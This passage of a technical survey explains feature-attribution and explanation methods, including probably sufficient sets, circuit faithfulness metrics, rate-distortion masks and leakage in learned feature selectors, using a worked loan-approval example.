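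No rule gives a sensible set for the eleven equal votes. Top-3 picks three features arbitrarily, the 80% rule picks nine arbitrarily, and Massi's threshold leaves out all eleven.

Conti and colleagues call the share rule a "sufficiency constraint", but it only requires the selected features to have a sufficient share of the scores and doesn't guarantee the prediction. They also prove that the selected set is very likely to stay the same between runs if the scores vary little enough compared with the gaps between them and the distance from the cut-off. Larger variation can change the set. In the table, the top four scores add up to 0.83, but if random sampling lowered that total to 0.79, job tenure would enter the set.

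### Circuits inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks make the same kind of cut when they look for a circuit, a set of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the usual procedure, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe in *MIB*, a method scores every component or connection, and those above a threshold form the circuit.

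To test a circuit, researchers run the network while replacing the signals outside the circuit, for example with signals from a different sentence. Mueller and colleagues measure its faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer over the one that would be right for the other sentence. C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the network's preference, and 1 means it recovers all of it.

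A method could look better or worse just because of its threshold. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore tests each method's circuits at many sizes. If Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the network's connections, the benchmark's two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the whole network's behaviour, so 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both using circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections.

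Suppose faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10% of the network, and then stays at 1. CPR is then 0.95 and CMD is 0.05. The two measures can conflict because some components work against the right answer. A circuit without them can have a faithfulness above 1, which raises CPR but worsens CMD. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a CPR of 3.20 for one method.

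Integrating over circuit sizes makes the comparison of methods fairer, but it does not determine whether a particular component belongs to the circuit. It also gives little weight to small circuits, even though these are the easiest for people to study. Sizes up to 1% of the network cover a hundredth of the range, so a complete failure there adds only 0.01 to CMD.

The rule for choosing connections matters even when the scores stay the same. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that 9.1% of the connections in one experiment had positive scores on some samples of the data and negative scores on others. On the name-completion task with GPT-2, selecting connections by absolute score, the usual method, gave a CMD of 0.041. Reserving a share of the places for connections with positive scores lowered it to 0.022, while removing connections with unstable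 signs raised it to 0.097. The best rule varied between models and tasks.

Even a connection's absence from a faithful circuit is weak evidence that the network does not use it. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a sequence. Repeated runs under the same conditions kept different connections, but the circuits did the same computation. When several connections can do the same work, small differences determine which of them the pruning removes first, which resembles the order effect in the deletion algorithm.

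### Misranked circuits

Integrating over sizes assumes that the better circuit has higher faithfulness at each size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched those of the intact network. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network, except on one task, where they counted valid answers. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

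The study covered four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in small models with known circuits. Geng and colleagues first made circuits by swapping components in and out of reference circuits, and found misranked pairs on all 14 tasks. They then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, for three ways of replacing the signals outside the circuit:

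| Discovery method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, apart from ties, so faithfulness does carry information. The mistakes with signals from other prompts were also mostly small, and lost an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points of behaviour. With zeros, the mistakes for Edge-SP lost an average of 11.75 points. A different faithfulness score, closer to the benchmark's, misranked 16.4% of the pairs when the signals came from other prompts.

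Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the conditions the circuit works in. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking for 96 pairs. Because they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, the result shows that replaced signals can cause misranking, but not how much of it they cause overall. They also judge circuits by their behaviour, and a circuit can give the right answers without containing the mechanism the network uses.

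### What the labels recover

Defenders of yes-or-no explanations can reply that the labels already express degrees. A necessary feature matters more than one that is merely relevant, which matters more than an irrelevant one. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, also call a feature useful if changing it alone alters the model's output for at least one possible input. For applicant B, the credit history and the guarantor are irrelevant but useful, while the postcode is neither relevant nor useful. With necessary and merely relevant features, that makes four levels, all defined exactly and without arbitrary cut-offs.

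Four levels may be all an applicant needs when a decision depends on a few features. They work less well when many features contribute similarly, as in the majority example, where all eleven votes fall on the same level. The levels also rank features without showing how far apart they are, so they cannot express that income counts six times as much as a guarantor.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes themselves use numbers to rank features. For each feature, they count the inputs for which changing it alters the output. In the lender's original rule, the count is 12 for income and 4 for credit history. These counts are the same for applicants A and B, but other researchers use sufficient reasons to compute scores for individual predictions.

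## Can a set of features be sufficient only most of the time?

An exact sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, so a few rare exceptions can make it long. Koriche and colleagues describe an approved loan applicant whose exact explanation might need six conditions, including citizenship, account age and time in employment. The model might approve 98% of applicants who meet two of those conditions: an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. The shorter explanation is easier to use, as long as the reader knows that it doesn't hold for the other 2%.

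Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, gave this idea its standard definition. Let a be the instance and z a random input. A set S is probably sufficient at level δ if

Pr( f(z) = f(a) | zᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ

Researchers call the probability on the left the precision of S. Each feature is still either in the set or not, but the guarantee is now graded. When δ = 1, the definition gives the exact sufficient sets again.

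For applicant A, the precision of a set S is v(S), so we can use the values that produced the SHAP scores to check which sets pass. A probably sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it passes.

| Level δ | Minimal sets for A's approval |
|---|---|
| up to 3/8 | the empty set |
| above 3/8, up to 1/2 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
| above 1/2, up to 3/4 | {x1} |
| above 3/4 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |

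At δ = 0.75, the lender can explain the approval by the stable income alone, but any higher δ requires a second feature. The credit history is in a minimal set at 0.5, in none at 0.75, and in one at 0.9, so the choice of δ changes a feature's label, much as the tolerance did for interest rates.

Precision also shows some differences between features that the labels don't show. In the points system, where income earns 3 points and four other features earn 1 each, all five features had the same label. But income alone has a precision of 15/16, because the applicant is then rejected only if the other four features are all absent. The guarantor alone has a precision of 9/16, barely above the 1/2 when nothing is known about the applicant.

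### Why an extra feature can weaken the guarantee

For applicant B, who lacks only the stable income, the probability of refusal depends on what is fixed:

| Features fixed at B's values | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| x2 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 |

Fixing the credit history lowers the precision because a good history makes refusal less likely. An exact sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains features, but a set that is sufficient only most of the time may not, because an outcome shared by most applicants in a group may be shared by only a minority in part of that group. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, point out that fixing or freeing a feature changes both the number of inputs that match the set and the number of those that keep the prediction, so their ratio can rise or fall.

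The deletion algorithm relied on exact sufficiency. Suppose it looks for a probably sufficient set for B at δ = 0.6 and tries to free the income first. With the other three features fixed, the probability of refusal is only 1/2, so the algorithm keeps the income. It then frees the other three features and stops at {x1}. But the income could now be freed too, because the empty set has a precision of 5/8.

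A second pass would correct that mistake, but extra passes do not always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the full set has a precision of 1 and the empty set 5/8, but every set in between has a precision of 1/2. At δ = 5/8, an algorithm that frees one feature at a time therefore cannot get from the full set to the empty one.

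Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, call a set locally minimal if it passes but fails if any single feature is removed. With exact sufficiency, every locally minimal set is also minimal. This is not always true when a set only has to be sufficient most of the time. In the three-feature example, the full set is locally minimal but not minimal.

Even a truly minimal set can be a poor explanation. At δ = 0.6, the empty set is the only minimal explanation of B's refusal, since the lender refuses most applicants anyway. This explanation is correct, but it omits the fact that B's missing income guarantees refusal. A high precision is informative only when compared with the precision of the empty set.

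### Ways around the problem

One response is to accept locally minimal sets, which a program can find without examining every subset. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva report that 99.8% of the sets found this way were minimal in earlier experiments on decision trees. Their own algorithms estimate precision by sampling or approximate counting. On binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values, the resulting explanations were one-third to two-thirds shorter than exact ones.

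The order of removal still matters. In one of their examples, with δ = 0.7, trying to remove feature 3 first leads to the set {1, 2}, while another order leads to {3}. Both sets are minimal, but the first has twice as many features.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues instead changed the definition. Their version limits the probability that a random input both matches S and gets a different prediction:

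Pr( f(z) ≠ f(a) and zᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S ) ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest acceptable probability of an exception, so smaller values are stricter. Fixing another feature can remove exceptions but never add any, so the deletion algorithm works again. For applicant B, the probability of an exception is 3/8 with nothing fixed, 1/4 with the credit history fixed and 0 with the income fixed. The hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets also holds.

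This version has a serious drawback, because the probability also falls when a set merely matches fewer people. For applicant A, the probability is 5/8 with nothing fixed and 5/16 with only the postcode fixed. At a limit of 1/3, the postcode alone would count as an explanation of A's approval, even though the lender does not use it and applicants from that district are no more likely to be approved than anyone else.

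### How hard the sets are to find

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the search is harder than the search for exact reasons in one respect, because even checking a single set requires counting. The class PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs pass a test. NPᴾᴾ contains problems that combine an NP search with such counting. For Boolean circuits, which are models built from "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a probably sufficient set of at most k features exists is among the hardest problems in NPᴾᴾ. This holds for any δ that is at least 1/2 and below 1. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so the difficulty carries over to them.

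The counting is less of an obstacle in practice. The difference between a precision of 0.95 and 0.9499 rarely matters, and a program can estimate precision by running the model on random inputs. Finding a small set remains hard even with such estimates. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. If the smallest set is not empty, returning all d features gives a set at most d times as large, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee a much better result in the worst case.

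Matching inputs are easy to count in a decision tree because every input follows exactly one path. A program can count the matching inputs on each path and add up the counts. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) use this method in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* to calculate precision in polynomial time. In their example, two features are needed to guarantee the prediction, but one of them alone preserves it for 15 of the 16 matching inputs.

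Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal probably sufficient set for a decision tree. The deletion algorithm, however, quickly finds a minimal exact reason for a tree, a contrast that *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls striking. Kozachinskiy's *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) showed that even approximating the size of the smallest probably sufficient set is hard.

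Arenas and colleagues also found that the problem is easy for two kinds of model. One is a decision tree in which each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, so a program can treat the branches almost separately. The other is a monotonic model for which counting is easy, such as the lender's rule. In such a model, each of an applicant's values either never helps the decision or never hurts it. An algorithm can safely drop any value that never helps, such as B's credit history. Once only helpful values remain, dropping more of them can never raise the precision, so repeated passes cannot stop while more values could still be dropped.

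Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, extended the easy cases for locally minimal sets. The main results are:

| Kind of model | What an algorithm can find |
|---|---|
| Boolean circuits and neural networks | smallest sets are hard to find and hard to approximate |
| Decision trees | locally minimal sets in polynomial time, but not minimal or smallest ones unless P = NP |
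| Decision trees whose branches share few features | minimal and smallest sets in polynomial time |
| Monotonic models with easy counting | minimal sets in polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | locally minimal sets, in time that depends on the size of the numbers in the model |

### Linear models

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) show that accepting a tiny loss of certainty can make an explanation much shorter. Their example has 1,000 yes-or-no features, all equal to 1. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. An exact sufficient reason needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and the rest are set by coin flips, the rest add about 500 on average,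 and the total reaches 1,250 with a probability above 0.999999.

Calculating a linear model's precision exactly is intractable in general, but estimating it by random sampling is tractable. By a standard bound, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any precision to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

Choosing the features is also simple when they are independent coin flips. Each feature gets a score equal to the size of its weight, positive if its value supports the decision and negative if it opposes it. The best set of k features is the k with the highest scores. In one of Subercaseaux and colleagues' examples, the scores are 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1, and fixing the first three features in that order raises the precision from 1/4 to 1/2, then 7/8, then 1.

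A set's true precision may lie so close to δ that sampling cannot determine whether the set reaches δ. The algorithm therefore draws a new level at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which makes such a near-tie unlikely. It then uses binary search to find the smallest number of features that reaches the new level. With high probability, the result is a smallest set for that level. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 1/ε. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe linear models as the first class with such a result.

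The user gets a set for a level near δ, and its size may not be close to that of the smallest set for δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a slight increase in the level can multiply the number of features needed by almost the square root of d. They also report that the method is already slow in practice with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure.

### The assumed distribution of inputs

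Unlike exact sufficiency, precision depends on how common each input is, so it is undefined until someone chooses a distribution over inputs. Most of the theory treats features as independent fair coin flips. On that assumption, applicant A's stable income has a precision of 3/4. Under the same lending rule, the precision would fall to 0.19 if only 10% of applicants had a good history and 10% had a guarantor, independently. It would be 1 if everyone without a good history had a guarantor.

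Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who learns that 95% of applicants with the same few features would also be rejected. If coin flips set the other features, the figure means that 95% of the possible ways to fill in the rest of the form lead to rejection. It describes actual applicants only if the other features are drawn from a distribution that matches the bank's applicants.

Some researchers prefer inputs that resemble the instance. Koriche and colleagues make an input's probability proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features on which it differs from the instance. The user chooses σ, and σ = 0 gives coin flips. For applicant A, the choice has a large effect:

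| σ | Precision with nothing fixed | Precision with x1 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

When σ = 2, the empty set passes at δ = 0.75, because most applicants who resemble A get the loan. A more local distribution makes every set for A look more sufficient, so a reported precision is hard to interpret without σ or some other description of the distribution.

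The choice also affects which algorithms work. A problem that is hard under coin flips is also hard in any broader setting that includes them, but the fast methods may not carry over. For example, picking the highest scores in a linear model can fail when some features are much more common than others, because fixing a feature with a large weight helps little if it almost always has the helpful value anyway.

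### Necessity as a second quantity

Precision measures how often a condition leads to the outcome. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, add the reverse question of how often the outcome comes with the condition. For a condition c and an outcome y, they define

probability of sufficiency = P( f(z) = y | c holds for z )

probability of necessity = P( c holds for z | f(z) = y )

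They compare these to precision and recall, the standard measures of a search or a classifier. With the lender's 16 equally common applicants and approval as the outcome, the values are:

| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| stable income | 3/4 | 1 |
| good credit history | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| income and good history | 1 | 2/3 |
| income and either a good history or a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
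| postcode | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Every approved applicant has an income, and two thirds have a good credit history. The postcode's necessity of 1/2 is not evidence that the postcode matters, because half of all applicants live there. Like precision, necessity has to be compared with the base rate.

This kind of necessity describes approvals in general, not what would happen to one person. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines the probability of necessity counterfactually, as the share of people with both the condition and the outcome who would lose the outcome without the condition. For a good credit history this share is 1/2, because half of the approved applicants who have one also have a guarantor and would still get the loan without it. Applicant A is in that half. Watson and colleagues can express both kinds of necessity in their framework because they treat Pearl's quantity as the degree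 to which lacking the condition is sufficient for the opposite outcome.

The LENS algorithm lists each condition that reaches a chosen level of sufficiency, unless a simpler alternative also does. It then reports the share of the outcome that these conditions cover together. Watson and colleagues, who developed LENS, also note that v(S) is a probability of sufficiency when the decision is positive. A SHAP value is therefore the average increase in sufficiency from adding a feature to each set it could join, including many sets that nobody would offer as an explanation.

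On data about German credit applicants and spam emails, the best LENS set of each size from one to nine had higher sufficiency than the same number of top SHAP features. LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP does not, so the result mainly shows that the top SHAP features are not reliably the most sufficient set. Watson and colleagues also compared LENS with Anchors, an explainer that looks for conditions with high precision. Anchors missed a required level of 0.9 for 14 of 100 credit applicants, while LENS met it for all of them. But LENS has to go through every combination of features, so it cannot handle raw images. The researchers first reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

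### Trading sufficiency against necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, combine the two ideas in a single search. Let f_S be the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary, and let f_∅ be the average when everything varies. They measure two gaps:

- The sufficiency gap is the distance between f(a) and f_S. It is small if keeping S preserves the prediction.
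- The necessity gap is the distance between f_∅ and the average output when only the features outside S are kept. It is small if removing S takes the model back to its average output.

A set is ε-sufficient or ε-necessary if the corresponding gap is at most ε. For a yes-or-no model, ε-sufficient means a precision of at least 1 − ε. For applicant A, the gaps are:

| Set S | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
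|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| {x2} | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| {x1, x2} | 0 | 1/8 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 0 | 0 |

Only income is logically necessary to A's approval, but removing it does not completely close the necessity gap. With the credit history and the guarantor kept, the chance of approval is still 1/2, above the average of 3/8. Closing the gap requires removing all three features that the lender uses.

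Bharti and colleagues then look for a set of limited size that minimises

α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap)

where α runs from 0, for necessity only, to 1, for sufficiency only. If the minimum is ε, the set's sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and its necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α).

They also define a stricter property that still holds when features are added. A set is super-sufficient if it and every larger set that contains it are ε-sufficient. For applicant B at ε = 0.4, the empty set is sufficient but not super-sufficient, because adding the credit history produces a set that is not sufficient. A super-sufficient set must share a feature with every ε-necessary set, as long as ε is less than half the distance between f(a) and f_∅. If the two sets shared no feature, removing the necessary set would leave the whole super-sufficient set in place, and the model's output would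 have to be close to both f(a) and f_∅. This is a graded counterpart of the rule that every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive set.

The link to Shapley values treats S as one player and all the other features together as a second player. The value of a set is minus its sufficiency gap. With two players, the Shapley value of S is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Let D be the distance between f(a) and f_∅. When S comes first, it adds D minus its sufficiency gap. When it comes last, it adds at least D minus its necessity gap. Therefore

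Shapley value of S ≥ D − ½ × (sufficiency gap) − ½ × (necessity gap)

Minimising the combined gap at α = 1/2 thus maximises a lower limit on the Shapley value of S. For {x1, x2} the limit is 5/8 − 1/16 = 9/16, which is also the exact value. This value scores the pair as a whole and is not divided between income and credit history. The method also doesn't reproduce the usual scores for single features. For example, {x1} gets 7/16 in the two-player game, while the SHAP value of x1 is 11/24.

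In the loan model, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are the best pairs for any α above 0, so the trade-off hardly matters. It mattered more in the experiments by Bharti and colleagues, who trained a model on Californian census data to predict from ten features whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 100 people, they found the best sets of up to three, six and nine features while increasing α. With a limit of three, the chosen features changed steadily across the whole range of α, but with a limit of six, most of the change came as soon as sufficiency received any weight.

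In the image experiments on brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all, since one was enough to preserve the prediction. Someone using only these regions to locate the bleeding would therefore miss some of it. The necessary regions included at least part of every haemorrhage. However, masking them in one scan lowered the model's output only to about 0.64, its output for the average image. Regions count as necessary here if masking them returns the output to this baseline, and the baseline itself favoured a haemorrhage.

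The sufficient region for a network that detects smiles was just the mouth. When Bharti and colleagues kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth to fit, the new mouth also smiled, because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. The necessary region also included the eyes and dimples, and when they removed it, half of the generated faces had no smile. Established attribution methods often found sufficient regions in these tests but not necessary ones, although the comparison covered only 20 scans and 100 faces.

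The researchers could not test every set of pixels in the scans, so they let each pixel's membership take any value between 0 and 1. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) sets up such a relaxation by restating the condition on precision as a limit on how much the output may be distorted.

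## Can a single feature be partly in the explanation?

Rate-distortion theory studies how much detail a compressed file can lose before the copy becomes too inaccurate. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) applies the idea to explanations through a story about Alice and Bob. Alice has a picture that a network classifies as a monkey, and she can send Bob only a few of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the same network. For Bob to get the same answer, Alice should send the pixels that mattered most, and those pixels are the explanation.

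### From a set to a mask

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* turns the idea into a procedure. Let x be the instance and f the model.

1. Choose a set S of features and keep them at the instance's values.
2. Replace every other feature with random noise n, and call the resulting input y.
3. Measure the distortion, D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²], where E is the average over the noise.
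4. Look for the smallest set whose distortion is at most a chosen limit ε.

For a yes-or-no model, the distortion is half the probability that the prediction changes, so the search finds the smallest probably sufficient set. For applicant A, keeping no features gives a distortion of 5/16, keeping income gives 1/8, and keeping income and credit history gives 0. Distortion also suits numerical outputs such as an interest rate, because a small change in the output adds less distortion than a large one.

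Searching through sets is too slow for a large network. The method therefore replaces the set with a mask s, which gives each feature a value between 0 and 1, and blends the feature with noise in that proportion:

yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ

A value of 1 keeps the feature, 0 replaces it, and 0.7 mixes 70% of the original value with 30% noise. The size of the set becomes the sum of the mask values, and the problem becomes

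minimise D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d)

where λ is the price of keeping features. A program can now adjust the mask in small steps, always in the direction that lowers the total. It stops when no small step helps, which may happen before it reaches the best mask.

### What a value of 0.5 means

Take the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the instance (1, 1), whose output is 4. Let the noise for the two features be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write t₁ = 1 − s₁ and t₂ = 1 − s₂ for the hidden share of each feature. Hiding them lowers the average output by 3t₁ + t₂ and gives the output a variance of 9t₁² + t₂². The distortion is half the squared drop plus half the variance:

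D = ½(3t₁ + t₂)² + ½(9t₁² + t₂²) = 9t₁² + 3t₁t₂ + t₂²

If the mask keeps all of x₁, the total to minimise is t₂² + λ(2 − t₂), which is lowest at t₂ = λ/2. Starting to hide x₁ as well would raise the distortion at a rate of 3t₂ = 3λ/2 and save only λ, so it does not pay. The function is bowl-shaped and has no better minimum elsewhere. For any λ up to 2, the solution is therefore

s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 − λ/2

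The table also covers larger values of λ and compares the mask with the best choice when each feature must be either kept or replaced.

| λ | s₁ | s₂ | Best yes-or-no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | keep both |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | keep both, or x₁ only |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.1 | keep x₁ only |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0 | keep x₁ only |
| 15 | 0.33 | 0 | keep neither |

The mask value for x₂ falls from almost 1 to 0 as λ increases, even though the model and the instance stay the same. It is the amount of x₂ worth keeping at the chosen λ, not a share of importance. The Shapley values, measured from the average output of 0, are 3 and 1. The mask values are in that ratio only at λ = 4/3, and nothing about the model makes that λ the right choice.

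The value of s₂ depends on the noise and the definition of distortion as well as on λ. At λ = 1, s₂ is 0.5 with this noise, but it would be 0 if the replacement were always 0, and 0.67 if the noise had a variance of 2. Macdonald and colleagues leave out the ½ in the definition of distortion, which would raise s₂ to 0.75 at the same λ.

Middle values appear only because the method blends. Hiding half of x₂ causes a quarter of the distortion of hiding all of it, so a partial blend can give the lowest total. If s₂ = 0.5 instead meant keeping x₂ whole half the time, the total would be an average of the totals for yes-or-no sets. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it, so some mask made only of zeros and ones would always do at least as well.

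Blending also requires features that can take intermediate values. A pixel can be grey, but the lender's rule isn't defined for a value halfway between having a guarantor and not having one.

### Using the order instead of the values

Macdonald and colleagues accept that a mask value often means little by itself and say that the order of the features is what matters. In the example, the mask value of x₂ shrinks before that of x₁ as the penalty rises, which correctly ranks x₁ first.

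They replace the penalty with a limit k on the sum of the mask values. With a limit of 1, the example gives the mask (1, 0). One of their variants solves the problem for several limits and averages the masks. If each mask contains only zeros and ones, a feature's average is the share of limits at which the method keeps it. That number has a clear meaning, though it depends on which limits the analyst tries. Another variant searches directly for the feature order with the lowest average distortion across all limits, but it needs far more memory.

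Both variants beat the original method on two image datasets. The test fixed features in order of relevance and measured how fast the distortion fell, which is close to what the variants were built to optimise.

The order also depends on how the analyst describes the input. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier that responds to a point's direction from the origin but hardly to its distance. Neither the horizontal nor the vertical position is enough on its own to preserve the output, but if the features are instead angle and distance, the angle is enough. For photographs, they mask wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different places and scales, and the resulting explanations are simplified pictures instead of scattered pixels.

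They fill the hidden parts with plain noise, although a generative model could fill them in more realistically. If a generator always adds a car near a traffic light, a mask may leave out a car that the classifier uses, because the generator will put it back.

### Selectors that learn to choose

A rate-distortion explanation requires a new search for every instance. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, instead train one network, the selector, to pick k features for any instance. They train it together with a second network, the predictor, which receives only those features and learns to reproduce the output of the model under study. The selector learns to choose features that help the predictor do this. Once trained, the selector explains an instance in a single pass, whereas LIME and the common sampling method for SHAP values need thousands of runs of the model.

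Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and choosing a feature is all or nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore use a continuous stand-in for the choice during training. If the selector gives feature i a probability pᵢ, the stand-in is

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where the G's are random numbers from a fixed distribution and τ, the temperature, controls how close the result is to a real choice. Without the random numbers, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature that Chen and colleagues use, the weights are 0.9998 and 0.0002. The method draws k such sets of weights, takes the largest weight for each feature, and multiplies the features by the result. When the time comes to explain an instance, it reports the k features with the highest scores. The partial values are a training device, and the user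 receives an ordinary yes-or-no list.

### When the choice itself gives the answer away

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a selector and a predictor that learn together can use the choice of features as a code for the prediction. In the loan model, the selector could keep only the postcode for applicants who will get the loan and only the guarantor for everyone else, with a recognisable filler in the empty fields. The predictor would then get every decision right by checking which field was kept. The explanation would give the postcode as the reason for every approval, although the lender's rule does not use the postcode.

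Researchers call this leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) distinguishes label leakage, where the selection encodes the answer, from feature leakage, where it encodes the values of unselected features.

Training can reward the second kind. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. Temperature always matters, because it determines which sales figures count. But the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "warm". The predictions are then as good as before, and the explanation is one feature shorter. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the selector can hide a feature of this kind at least as often as its most common state occurs, without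 reducing accuracy.

In their experiments, the sign of one feature determined which of the others mattered, so the proof allows that feature to be left out of the explanation half the time. INVASE, an earlier selector, identified it in about 51% of cases, and Chen and colleagues' method did so in about 58%.

Jethani and colleagues prevent such codes by training the predictor first, on randomly chosen sets of features, so that a code cannot develop through joint training with the selector. Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace hidden values with random draws from each feature's own distribution, so that hidden features no longer leave a recognisable gap. Their selector gives each feature a mask value between 0 and 1 and counts the feature as important if the value is above 0.5. It found the switching feature in a median of 100% of cases. It did less well on real credit-card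 data with artificial labels, where 28 to 39% of the features it selected in the switching tests were wrong.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible, but only for masks of zeros and ones, with replacements that fit the values of the kept features. The proof also assumes that the set of kept features is fixed, whereas a selector chooses it based on the instance. Suppose the postcode is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is unrelated to the loan decision, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A selector keeps the postcode when it matches the decision and otherwise redraws it at random. Half the postcodes match by chance and are kept, and half of the redrawn ones match too, so the postcode that the predictor receives agrees with the decision 75% of the time.

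A predictor can sometimes recover a feature's exact value when the feature is only partly masked. Suppose credit history x is 0 or 1, its mask value is 0.4 for every applicant, which is below the cut-off, and the replacement n is a random 0 or 1. The blend 0.4x + 0.6n can be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Each result comes from only one combination of x and n, so a predictor that can tell the four numbers apart can recover x exactly. If the replacement is always 0, even a mask value of 0.01 hides nothing, since the predictor can multiply by 100. The predictor may therefore have made full use of a feature that falls below the cut-off. The claim that it did not use the feature's value requires a mask value of exactly 0, and even then the selection of features may carry information about that value.

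### Soft and hard masks in image models

How much a soft mask leaks in practice is a question that Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested on vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. Aniraj and colleagues built a model with two stages. The first divides the object into parts, such as a bird's head and wings. The second looks at each part separately and predicts attributes from it, such as the colour of the beak. They compared three ways of separating the parts:

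- Soft masks weight each patch by the probability that it belongs to the part, so a little information from the other patches gets through.
- Hard masks assign each patch to one part and block everything else. But a hard choice gives the first stage no signal about how to improve.
- Straight-through training uses the hard masks to make predictions and the soft masks to work out the adjustments.

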